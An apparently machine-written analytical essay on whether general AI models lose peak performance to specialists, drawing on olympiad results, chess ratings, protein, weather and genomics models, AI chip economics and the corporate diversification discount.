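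AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It was trained by reinforcement learning, using Lean to confirm which proofs were correct. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a program that worked out what followed from them. People first had to translate the olympiad problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

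In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each used a general reasoning model, rather than a specialized one, on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. An advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Gemini's proofs, while former medalists marked OpenAI's.

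The problems differ from year to year, so the seven extra points are only a rough measure of progress. The general models also worked without translation, a separate geometry program or extra days, which is stronger evidence.

Formal systems remained competitive at the 2025 olympiad. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the problems, and Lean checked its proofs. Such checking helps anyone who would otherwise have to pay an expert to look for a subtle error in a long argument. But the advantage comes from the proof checker, which a general model can also use if it learns to write Lean.

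### How much extra compute explains

The general models were often newer and larger than the specialists they beat. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more compute than o1, which it had specialized to make o1-ioi. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It notes that the models also differed in age and scale, so the result doesn't mean that medical fine-tuning is useless.

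Compute and newer methods probably explain most of the win in programming. If OpenAI had given o3 the same extra training and selection procedure as o1-ioi, the result might well have been an even better specialist. The programming win therefore doesn't rule out that breadth substantially lowers peak performance, and neither do the wins in finance and mathematics. The role of compute is harder to judge for Medprompt, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published the size of the models involved.

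A company competing with the winner gains little from knowing that the winner spent more, because customers compare the products on offer. The general developer can also spend more partly because of its breadth, since it recovers its training costs from many markets.

Teams building specialized models can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from a general model, as NVIDIA's programming team did. But then they have to keep up with new releases. Med-PaLM 2 led on MedQA for about eight months before Medprompt overtook it, and o3 overtook o1-ioi within half a year of the 2024 olympiad. Unless a team can repeat its fine-tuning quickly and cheaply on each new base model, its specialized model will trail general ones much of the time.

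### Leaked test questions

A model can do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. Google's researchers checked Med-PaLM 2 for this by searching the base model's training text for long matching passages. They found matches for 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 21% of the questions matched, and the model scored 4.6 points higher on those than on the rest. Leaving them out would lower its overall score by about one point. The search would have missed paraphrased questions, though, and it covered Med-PaLM 2, the specialized model, but not GPT-4.

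Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until they had finished designing Medprompt, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest. This is good evidence that they hadn't fitted the prompts to the test, but it doesn't rule out that the questions were in GPT-4's training data.

Scores on new exams are more convincing because the questions are less likely to have been in the model's training data. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview 275 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training data ended, and it answered 98.2% correctly. The 2024 programming olympiad took place after o3's training cutoff, and OpenAI also searched the training data for the problems. The 2025 mathematics problems were new as well. Leaked questions may have inflated some medical scores, but they can't account for the general trend.

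If a general model won because exam answers had leaked into its training data, developers of specialized models would have good reason to be relieved. Memorizing those answers doesn't make a model better at customers' own problems, as more compute does.

### General models with specialized practice

o3 and the olympiad version of Gemini are called general models, but they had practiced heavily for the tasks at which they beat specialists. Developers train such models intensively in programming and mathematics, so their skill in these subjects is not a by-product of broad training. Google DeepMind gave its olympiad Gemini additional practice in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

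That weakens the case that breadth alone produced the wins. But o3 improved at practical software engineering as well as contest problems, which is evidence against the view that a model must give up other work to excel at one thing. Both are programming, however, so this is little evidence about whether the same training helps or harms skill in law.

Medicine is a better place to look for transfer. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason step by step, and it scored almost six points higher on MedQA than GPT-4 with Medprompt. Practice at reasoning in other subjects may have caused much of that gain. Better medical training data could also have caused it, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to separate the two effects.

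Which explanation is right matters more to companies in fields that general models have not yet entered than to a hospital software company already losing customers to one. If reasoning skill transfers widely, a general model may overtake specialists in a field before its developer has done any work there. If the developer needs practice problems from each field, specialists should last longest where answers are hard to check or the necessary records are private.

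## Fields where specialized systems still win

Chess engines still beat every language model by a wide margin, and specialized systems led protein-structure prediction and weather forecasting in 2025. In genetics, small, narrow models often do as well as large ones trained on broader biological data. General models overtook specialists on exams and contests where both questions and answers are words or code.

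### Chess engines and language models

Chess ratings predict results. A player whose opponent is rated D points higher should score, with a draw counting as half a win,

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent should score about 9%, and one rated 800 points below should score about 1%. Ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable, so comparing engines with language models fairly requires rating them on the same scale.

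Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings for two general models and for Queen, their system, which combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela. The news site Novaknown (2026), in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed*, gives the paper's ratings for Queen's two halves. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on the chess site Lichess.

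| System | Type | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | Chess only | 2987 |
| Queen | Language model with Leela's network | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2071 |
| Queen without Leela's network | Small language model | 514 |

By the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 1% against Leela's network, which can play at this level without searching ahead. Full engines also search. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a Google DeepMind post by Oran Kelly (2026), contrasts engines that evaluate millions of positions per second with language models that rely on pattern recognition.

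The chess engine Stockfish 18 has ratings of 3829 and 4093 on two lists in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Both lists cover variants that change the starting position, so memorized openings can't explain its strength. The ratings come from games between engines, so we can't compare them directly with a language model's Lichess rating.

Newer language models are stronger but still far behind. The highest-rated one on the chessbenchllm leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, is Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, with a rating of 2243. That is roughly the level of a strong club player, but the rating is based on only 13 games, and its 95% confidence interval is 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 after 61 games.

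These ratings may be too high. The leaderboard includes Eubos, an engine with a fixed rating of 2357, which has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, a score that normally indicates a lead of more than 800 points over its opponents. Either Eubos mostly played weaker models, or the best models are overrated. Ratings also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 2071 in the table above, gets no more than 1587 on chessbenchllm, which makes a model forfeit if it plays an illegal move twice in a row. Most models have played few games there because the games are expensive.

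Language models are improving at chess. *LLM CHESS* (December 2025) reported that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3, had a higher rating than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611. But progress on other tasks doesn't reliably make models better at chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, has a higher rating on chessbenchllm than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The design of language models isn't the main obstacle to playing chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model of the same type as Meta's Llama that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. Such models read a sequence in one direction, which seems a poor fit for a board, but a version that could look in both directions rated only 50 points higher. A developer of general models could probably close much of the gap with specialized engines through enough chess training, but would gain little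 while better engines are free.

### Protein structures and weather

AlphaFold predicts where a protein's atoms sit in space from its sequence of amino acids. It also compares that sequence with related ones from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, holds this kind of evidence in a grid with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which the network updates repeatedly. The developers trained the network on structures that laboratories had already measured, so they could calculate every error as a distance.

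Weather models work on even less text-like data. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses that prediction as its next input. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast. Each predicted state contains about 236 million numbers, because the grid has about a million points with 227 quantities at each, such as wind and temperature at various heights. A language model that wrote one number per token at 1,000 tokens per second would need almost three days to write a single six-hour forecast.

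That limit comes from writing text, though, rather than from generality. A developer could give a general model a separate input and output for atmospheric grids. Its performance against specialists would then depend on whether anything it had learned from other data helped it predict wind. The specialists' lead in these two fields is weaker evidence that breadth reduces peak performance than their lead in chess, because general language models seldom compete with them directly.

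### Genes and cells

Biologists can switch off or boost a gene in a cell, which they call a *perturbation*, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. The about 20,000 human genes form some 200 million possible pairs, far too many to test, so researchers train models to predict the effects of perturbing the untested pairs.

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported in *Nature Methods* that deep networks did not yet outperform simple linear models at this task. The networks included foundation models pretrained on large collections of cells. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites broader benchmarks that came to similar conclusions. A typical linear model, in the form that *STRAND* (2026) sets out, predicts

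change in gene activity = W × (features of the gene and the cell) + b,

where W is a table of fitted weights and b is a fixed shift. For two genes at once, the simplest version just adds the separate effects. If perturbing gene A raises a third gene's activity by 3 units and perturbing gene B raises it by 2, the model predicts 5 for both together. A deep network can do better only where the genes interact and it has learned how.

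Later results have been mixed, but linear models have still beaten deep ones in some tests. *How Far Can Linear Go?* describes COMPASS, a linear method that splits each effect into a part specific to the cell type and a part shared by all cell types. COMPASS predicted effects in new cell types better than three deep models, GEARS, scGPT and State. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear model beat every deep variant on a standard dataset.

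*The Delta Gap* also warns that a common way of scoring predictions makes them look better than they are. If a perturbation changes the activity of 50 of 5,000 genes, a model that predicts no change at all gets the other 4,950 right, and its predicted levels correlate almost perfectly with the real ones. Researchers therefore need to correlate the predicted *changes* with the real changes.

By that measure, using GEARS to pick the most similar known perturbation and copying the response to it scored 0.211. Using the true answers to pick the perturbation instead raised the score to 0.592, so the training data contained much better matches than GEARS could find.

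However, *PerturBench* (2024) found that several deep models beat the linear one at predicting the effects of gene pairs, after training on every single-gene effect and 30% of the pairs. The linear model was still fairly strong, so most pairs seem to have roughly additive effects. *STRAND*'s deep model scored between 7.11 and 7.23 on a measure of how well predictions distinguish perturbations, while a linear model scored 5.0, the level expected by chance. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a new deep method that beat several simple ones. In the last two cases, the methods' developers chose the tests and ran them.

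None of these comparisons included a general language model. The foundation models were broad only in that they had learned from many kinds of cells. The linear models' success is evidence that pretraining on more biological data doesn't guarantee better predictions, but we can't infer from it how much performance a model loses by also learning an unrelated field such as law.

### Foundation models for a single science

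*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) made a similar comparison in three fields: genomics, satellite images and time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity demand. The baselines learned one task from labeled examples, without pretraining. Overall, the foundation models had not yet surpassed them. Slightly modified convolutional networks, a design from image recognition, matched some of the best foundation models. Even with little training data, where pretraining should help most, only one foundation model beat the baselines in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics.

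The study dates from November 2024, so newer foundation models may do better. Its main lesson is about tuning effort, as it was for medical models.

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares 40 genomic foundation models on 100 tasks in 13 categories, such as finding the regions of DNA that switch genes on. It leaves each model unchanged, trains a simple classifier on the model's output, and scores the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

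Larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and average score. But among 36 models trained on suitable DNA, Ledneva and colleagues found 25 cases in which a model beat one at least five times its size. No model was best at everything. Enformer, which ranked in the middle overall, was clearly best at predicting where proteins that control genes attach to DNA, while the GenomeOcean models led on viruses.

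In six pairs of models matched on design and roughly on size, those trained on many species scored 0.018 higher on average than those trained on human DNA alone. Breadth helped most with predicting which stretches of DNA are open to the cell's machinery (+0.076) and slightly lowered scores on viruses (−0.025). But in a seventh pair, a model trained on a curated set of genes from animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells beat one trained on a broader mix by 0.063. In genomics, a moderate amount of breadth seems to help, but choosing relevant data can help more.

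The 7-billion-parameter model Evo-1-131K had the wrong specialization for a benchmark in which 12 of the 13 categories concern complex cells. It was trained only on data from bacteria and similar simple organisms, and it ranked among the weakest models tested.

GENEB compares genomic models only with one another, so it doesn't show that they would beat a general language model. Full fine-tuning might also raise the models' scores or change their ranking.

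### What protects these specialists

Most of these fields have an exact objective. A chess game has a result, and the atoms of a protein have measurable positions, so a developer can train a model on millions of scored attempts without paying people to judge them. But programming also has an exact objective, and general models became very good at it. Clear scoring helps any developer who trains on the task, so it favors specialized systems only until developers of general models train on it too.

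Structure built into a model helps most when data are scarce. A linear perturbation model assumes that the effects of perturbations add up, which is often nearly true, so it needs to learn less from a few hundred noisy experiments. The advantage should shrink as data accumulate and more flexible models can learn the exceptions, much as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts.

Search is harder for a general model to match from memory. A chess engine improves its choice during play by examining the consequences of each move, and it can do so very quickly because evaluating a position takes little computation. A general model can also reason at length before it moves, but each step takes far more computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort costs about $3.95 per game on chessbenchllm. By contrast, Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match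 the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

### Small models that win on price

The clearest case on cost comes from the time-series tests in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. The winner there was an *autoregressive* model, a classical method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past ones:

next value = c + a₁ × (last value) + a₂ × (the value before that) + …

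A model of daily electricity demand might give a weight of 0.7 to yesterday's demand and 0.3 to demand on the same day last week. If those values were 100 and 120, it would predict 106. Researchers fitted a model of this kind on modern graphics chips, using values from far into the past. It forecast better than every open-source foundation model they tested. Selecting and fitting it took less than a third of the time needed to fine-tune any of those models once.

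In GENEB, MutBERT, with 86 million parameters, was nearly as accurate as a model with 3 billion at distinguishing DNA that codes for proteins from DNA that doesn't (0.894 versus 0.904). If computation is proportional to parameters, the larger model needs roughly 35 times as much per sequence, so a laboratory that screens millions of sequences would need a strong reason to use it for the extra 0.01. With only ten labeled examples, MutBERT scored higher, at 0.748 versus 0.694.

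These savings matter less when each answer is valuable or when few answers are needed. A company that needs 20 forecasts a year may prefer a general model that its staff already use, because paying an engineer to build a specialist would cost more than the computing.

### The specialist as a tool

A general system that isn't good at chess itself can still play superbly if it can run a chess engine. In a *tool call*, a language model writes a request, another program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads. The general model has to recognize when to use the tool, write the right request and interpret the result.

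A language model that can call a chess engine should play as well as the engine, since it can copy the engine's move. Explaining the move is harder, because the engine returns a move, a line of expected play and a numerical evaluation but no reasons, so the language model's explanation is a guess.

Queen is an attempt to do better by joining the two systems more closely than a tool call does. Bhaskar and colleagues added layers that let SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, read the intermediate calculations of Leela's network. They first trained these layers on questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces can give check, and then showed the model explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In seven further rounds, the model analyzed the positions after its most promising moves, combined those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and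 trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

Queen, which combines a language model with Leela's chess network, can explain its moves but plays worse than the network alone. It is rated 290 points lower, so it would score only about 16% against the network. A language model judged Queen's explanations nearly as coherent as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a coherent explanation may not give the real reason why Leela's network ranks a move first. Queen's language model lost all 32 games it played without the network, so almost all of the chess skill came from the specialist.

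A general system can also choose among several specialists. If it picked the best model for each of GENEB's 13 categories, the average score would be 0.656, compared with 0.568 for Omni-DNA-1B, a strong single model. This comparison overstates the gain a little because the best models are picked after seeing the results.

Tool use weakens the conclusion that a general AI must lose to specialists. A system that can call AlphaFold, like a model with specialists inside it, doesn't have to give up folding laundry to predict protein structures. This doesn't refute the claim that specialists perform best, since someone still has to build and improve them.

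### Who can use the specialist

Whether a tool gives anyone a competitive advantage depends on who else has it. Anyone can download the chess engine Stockfish and run it on a phone, so an AI company gains no edge over a chess school by connecting its model to Stockfish. Any advantage would have to come from what the company adds, such as better explanations or lessons.

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for anyone to use, including drug companies, but made the trained parameters of AlphaFold 3 available only for non-commercial research. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs could use AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. A rival with an excellent general model would still have to build its own equivalent or do without.

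A specialized system could protect a human institution from a general AI if the institution owns the system and refuses to share it. The general AI's owner could also gain an advantage by keeping the best specialized tools for its own model. Either advantage lasts only until someone else builds something as good. Bloomberg kept its financial language model private, but GPT-4 still outperformed it on questions that required calculation.

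## General-purpose and special-purpose computer chips

Computer chips allow something close to a controlled test of whether breadth reduces peak performance. Engineers can run the same task on a general-purpose chip, which can run any program, and on a circuit built only for that task, then measure the time and energy each uses. The dedicated circuit often performs many times better, yet general-purpose chips dominated computing for decades.

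### The overhead of running any program

A computer is *universal* if it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes how hard early machines were to adapt. The ENIAC of 1946 was universal in theory, but its users mostly calculated artillery tables and had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. Later computers stored their instructions in memory, so users could load a new program instead of rewiring the machine.

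To add two numbers, the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer fetches an instruction, decodes it, fetches the numbers, adds them and stores the result. A dedicated circuit can skip the instruction and pass the result straight to the next step. It can also use less precise arithmetic, while a general chip needs enough precision for its most demanding programs. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) note that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

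When engineers measured the energy needed to compress video in the common H.264 format, a general-purpose chip with four processors used about 500 times as much as a dedicated circuit. Most of the work consists of comparing small blocks of pixels with the previous frame to see where each block has moved. Each comparison takes many simple operations on small whole numbers, such as subtracting one pixel's value from another's. Each operation takes less than a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), but the general-purpose chip used about 140 picojoules per instruction.

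The engineers then customized the general chip. They first added instructions that apply one operation to many numbers at once, as graphics chips do. This cut energy use about tenfold, but the chip still used 50 times as much energy as the dedicated circuit. They then built hardware for each step of the compression, including a grid that compares 256 pixels at once. With this hardware, the chip was as fast as the dedicated circuit and used less than three times as much energy.

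The customized chip could still run other programs, so a chip can recover most of a specialist's efficiency and still be general-purpose. But the added hardware helps only with video and similar work, and it took a lot of effort to design. Customization also helps some tasks much less. The last step of the compression, in which each calculation depends on the one before, had only an eightfold drop in energy use. A program that spends most of its energy fetching data from memory would gain little from a dedicated circuit.

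### Google's first AI chip

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centers would have to double in size. Its engineers designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, and had it in use 15 months later. Google kept buying graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, to train the networks.

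Running a neural network mostly means multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the results. The first TPU did this in a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Inputs flowed from one multiplier to the next, so the chip read each input from memory once and used it many times. Its control circuits took up only 2% of its area.

Jouppi's team compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU that Google used in the same data centers. They tested six programs that made up 95% of the TPU's work. The table gives the TPU's speed relative to the GPU.

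| Type of network | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16.7 × | 60 × |
| Recurrent | 8 × | 1 × |
| Convolutional | 25.4 × | 26.3 × |

The TPU was on average about 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU, with each program weighted by how much Google used it. Servers with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as servers with GPUs. But one of the six programs ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU. Four of the six spent much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

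Part of the TPU's lead came from Google's need for quick answers. GPUs work best on large batches of requests, but users won't wait for a batch to fill. On one program, a 7-millisecond limit on response time held the GPU to 37% of its top speed and the TPU to 80%.

The TPU's own designers made the comparison. They turned off a setting that makes the GPU faster, because the extra heat would have meant fewer GPUs per server. They also left out a newer Nvidia design that lacked protection against memory errors. These choices may have widened the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a 15-fold difference.

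### Why general chips dominated for so long

Google discussed special-purpose chips as early as 2006 and decided against them. Few of its programs would have benefited, and its data centers had enough spare capacity to run those few at almost no extra cost. Most companies were in a similar position, because they already owned general-purpose computers.

General-purpose chips also improved quickly. Sales helped pay for better chips, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971. A special-purpose chip had to repay its design costs from a much smaller market before general-purpose chips caught up.

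An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a special chip costs $100 million to design and $12,000 per unit to make, and does the work of three general chips that cost $10,000 each. The number of units needed to recover the design cost is

design cost / (price of the general chips replaced − price of the special chip).

Each special chip saves $30,000 − $12,000 = $18,000, so the project pays for itself after about 5,600 units. If general chips double in speed at the same price before the special chip ships, the special chip replaces only one and a half of them, worth $15,000. The saving falls to $3,000 and the break-even point rises to about 33,000 units. If general chips become 2.5 times as fast, the project never pays for itself. The example leaves out electricity, which favors the special chip, and the cost of rewriting software, which favors the general one.

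### How slower progress changed the balance

Thompson and Spanuth argue that this protection for general chips has weakened. At its peak, CPU performance improved by 48% a year, or about 50-fold in a decade. From 2008 to 2013 it improved by 8% a year, or about twofold in a decade. If the special chip in the example takes 18 months to develop, it breaks even at about 21,000 units when CPUs improve at the faster rate and about 6,800 when they improve at the slower rate.

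Their own model compares a special chip with a series of improving CPUs over the special chip's lifetime. It gives these break-even volumes.

| Special chip's speed advantage | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × | 83,000 units | 15,000 units |
| 2 × | 1,000,000 units | 81,000 units |

The shift from CPUs to special-purpose chips will probably reinforce itself. As users with suitable work switch, less money goes into improving CPUs, so more users leave. Some can't switch because their work, such as running databases, doesn't suit special hardware. Others need too few chips to justify designing one, although they can rent special chips from cloud companies that build them.

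Special chips also depend on progress in transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, divide the improvement in *accelerators*, chips that speed up one kind of work, into two parts:

total gain = gain from better transistors × gain from better specialization.

The performance per unit area of Bitcoin-mining chips rose 510-fold in a few years. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and better specialization for about 1.7. GPU frame rates in video games rose as much as 16-fold, but specialization contributed a factor of 1.6 at most.

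These figures measure improvements from one special-purpose chip to another, but most of the benefit of specialization had come earlier. The best Bitcoin chips outperformed an ordinary AMD processor about 600,000-fold per unit of area, while the dedicated chips differed from one another by a factor of about 600. Switching to dedicated chips therefore improved performance roughly 1,000-fold, but a designer can make that switch only once. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain that a fixed, well-understood task is the easiest to build a chip for and soon leaves little to improve.

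They found that specialization was still bringing gains in neural networks, a younger field. *Defying Moore*, a later article on AI chips, gives a reason to expect further gains. It estimates that moving from 12-nanometer manufacturing to the much newer 3-nanometer process speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times, compared with the 8 times suggested by the traditional reading of Moore's law. In that estimate, about a quarter of the running time goes to moving data to and from memory, which smaller transistors don't speed up. The article also describes a specialized 12-nanometer design that outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100, GPUs built with newer processes, partly by leaving out high-precision arithmetic that AI doesn't need. That result comes from modeling, so a manufactured chip might do worse.

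### GPUs and custom chips in 2026

Whether a GPU counts as a specialist depends on the comparison. Thompson and Spanuth call it the most common specialized processor, because it does about 100 times as many calculations at once as a CPU but is slower at work that can't be split up. InvestorPlace's *The Rise of Custom AI Chips Is Breaking Nvidia's Grip* (2026) calls it general-purpose, because the same chip can train AI models, draw game graphics and simulate physics. This middle position helped GPUs commercially, because games gave them a large market before AI did, and programmers could adapt them to neural networks without waiting for a new chip.

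In May 2026, Nvidia still held about 70% of the market for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The article cites a projection that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. It also gives projected growth of 44.6% for those shipments, compared with 16.1% for GPUs from suppliers such as Nvidia. If GPUs make up the rest of the market, these rates imply a custom share of about 24% in 2025.

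In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training models to running them. In August, Sina's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026) reported that Bernstein analysts expected custom chips to gain share as spending shifted toward running models. Both could be right, since Chen describes the market at the time and Bernstein makes a forecast.

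Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies investing in custom chips. As expected from Thompson and Spanuth's argument, all of them need enough chips to repay the design costs. Smaller users can also benefit if a large company designs the chip. The investor site InvestorPlace reports that Anthropic agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Google's TPUs, starting in 2027.

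Since the first TPU, which was held back by slow memory, Google has improved its chips' memory speed more than their computing speed. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the seventh version reads from memory more than 200 times as fast as the first and can do about 50 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

The narrowest design is a chip for a single AI model, with the model's parameters built into its circuits. It wouldn't need to fetch parameters from memory, so it could be very fast and use little energy, but it couldn't run a newer model. *Defying Moore* gives 18 months as a typical time to develop a chip, whereas OpenAI's general model o3 overtook the specialized o1-ioi within half a year. A single-model chip therefore makes most sense for tasks where an old model stays good enough for years, such as recognizing a few spoken commands in a household appliance.

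### How far the comparison applies to AI models

The break-even calculation applies fairly well to AI models, because a company that builds a specialized model also has to recover a fixed cost before the next general model catches up. If progress in general models slowed as it did in CPUs, specialized models would keep their lead longer and more of them would be worth building.

The comparison between chips and AI models works less well for quality. A general-purpose chip normally gives the same answer as a dedicated circuit but takes longer and uses more energy. A general AI model may give a worse answer than a specialized one, and more time may not fix it. But an AI model can also improve at one task by learning another, while running spreadsheets doesn't make a CPU better at compressing video. We therefore can't use the 500-fold energy gap for video to estimate how much a model loses by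 learning both law and chemistry.

Chips are also harder to copy and change than models. In the example, each additional special chip costs $12,000, while another copy of a model's parameters costs almost nothing, although running it takes computing power. A developer can also continue training an existing model, often for far less than the original training cost, but can't retrain a chip. None of the six programs in Google's test was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so a chip tuned too closely to those six could have become obsolete within a few years.

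Specialized chips can make broad AI models cheaper to run. The first TPU did little except multiply and add, but neural networks for many tasks need those operations, so Google could use it for speech, vision, translation and search ranking.

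## Diversified firms and focused firms

Companies range from makers of a single product to conglomerates, which own several largely unrelated businesses. In 1978 the American conglomerate IT&T operated in 12 industries, according to *Why Firms Diversify* (2020). Economists can compare both kinds of company by their stock market value. Until about 2000, most researchers and practitioners believed that diversified firms were worth less on average than *focused* firms, which operate in a single industry, according to the survey *Corporate Diversification and Firm Value* (Erdorf, Hartmann-Wendels and colleagues, 2012). Economists have since disagreed about whether diversification causes the lower value.

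### How economists measure the discount

The divisions of a conglomerate have no share price of their own, so economists estimate their values from focused firms in the same industry. They divide each focused firm's market value (shares plus debt) by its annual sales to get a ratio called a *multiple*, and take the industry's median. A division's imputed value is its own sales times that multiple. The whole firm's *excess value* is

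ln(actual value / sum of the divisions' imputed values).

If the average excess value of diversified firms is negative, the shortfall is the *diversification discount*.

Suppose a firm has sales of 100 in an industry with a multiple of 1.5 and sales of 200 in one with a multiple of 0.9. Its imputed value is 150 + 180 = 330. If investors value the firm at 290, its excess value is ln(290/330), or about −0.13, so it is worth 12% less than the estimate.

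Lang and Stulz (1994), in *Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, used a different measure, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. By this ratio, diversified American firms were worth less than comparable portfolios of focused firms throughout the 1980s. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, developed the method based on multiples and estimated an average loss in value of 13% to 15% between 1986 and 1991. The loss was smaller when a firm's divisions were in related industries.

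### Why breadth could lower a firm's value

A diversified firm has an *internal capital market*, in which headquarters collects the divisions' profits and decides where to invest them. Headquarters may know the divisions better than a bank would, but it may also favor the wrong ones. Berger and Ofek found that overinvestment and subsidies between divisions contributed to the loss of value. *The cost of diversity* (1998) presents a model in which a headquarters with limited power sends money to the least efficient divisions, and the damage grows as the divisions' prospects diverge. In data on American firms from 1979 to 1993, diversified firms misallocated investment.

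A firm that splits capital equally between its divisions loses more when their prospects differ more. Suppose headquarters gives two divisions $50 million each to avoid conflict between them. If they earn returns of 13% and 12%, the firm makes $12.5 million, when it could have made $13 million by giving all the money to the better one. If they earn 20% and 5%, it still makes $12.5 million but could have made $20 million.

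Managers may also diversify for their own benefit. Running a larger company can bring higher pay and more prestige, and a manager whose career depends on one employer is safer if that employer has several sources of income.

Diversification may also hurt a firm's performance by dividing its managers' attention. Schommer, Richter and Karna (2019), in *Does the Diversification–Firm Performance Relationship Change Over Time?*, review the argument that managers can process only so much information about dissimilar businesses. This is a case of dilution, unlike favoritism and empire building, which arise from conflicts of interest between people and need not affect other kinds of generalist.

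Transfer can offset these costs, because a firm can use a brand or a research result in a second industry and still use it in the first. *Why Firms Diversify* found that large or diversified firms with few such information-based assets were unusually likely to become targets of hostile takeovers. This is consistent with breadth helping mainly when a firm's businesses have knowledge to share.

### Whether diversification causes the discount

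Firms that diversify may be worth less than focused firms even before they do so. A company in a declining industry probably has a low share price and a good reason to look for another business. Lang and Stulz noticed that firms that chose to diversify were poor performers.

Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, used three statistical methods to account for firms' choice to diversify. The discount always shrank, and sometimes it became a premium. An earlier version, Campa and Kedia (1999), also looked at firms that narrowed their business. The firms that chose to refocus tended to be more valuable ones, so their higher values don't prove that refocusing helped. Villalonga (2004) also used three methods, two of which compared diversifying firms with others that had been about as likely to diversify but hadn't. The discount disappeared under all three.

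*Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, 1998; final version 2002) looks at the businesses that firms buy and shows with an example how a harmless acquisition can create a discount.

| Firm | Sales | Market value | Industry multiple | Imputed value | Excess value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 100 | 115 | 1.15 | 115 | 0% |
| Target | 65 | 70 | 1.25 | 81 | −15% |
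| Combined firm | 165 | 185 | – | 196 | −6% |

The combined firm is worth exactly what the acquirer and the target were worth separately. It shows a discount only because the target was already cheap for its industry.

In the July 2000 version of the paper, Graham and colleagues examined 286 acquisitions. The buyers' excess value fell by about 6% over the two years around the purchase. Most of that fall is explained by the companies they bought, which had traded at an average discount of about 9% in their last year of independence. In a second sample, of single-business firms that began to report additional segments, average excess value dropped from about zero to −13%. The acquired units' earlier discounts explained about half of that drop. Firms that added segments through internal growth, or just by changing how they reported their accounts, had no discount.

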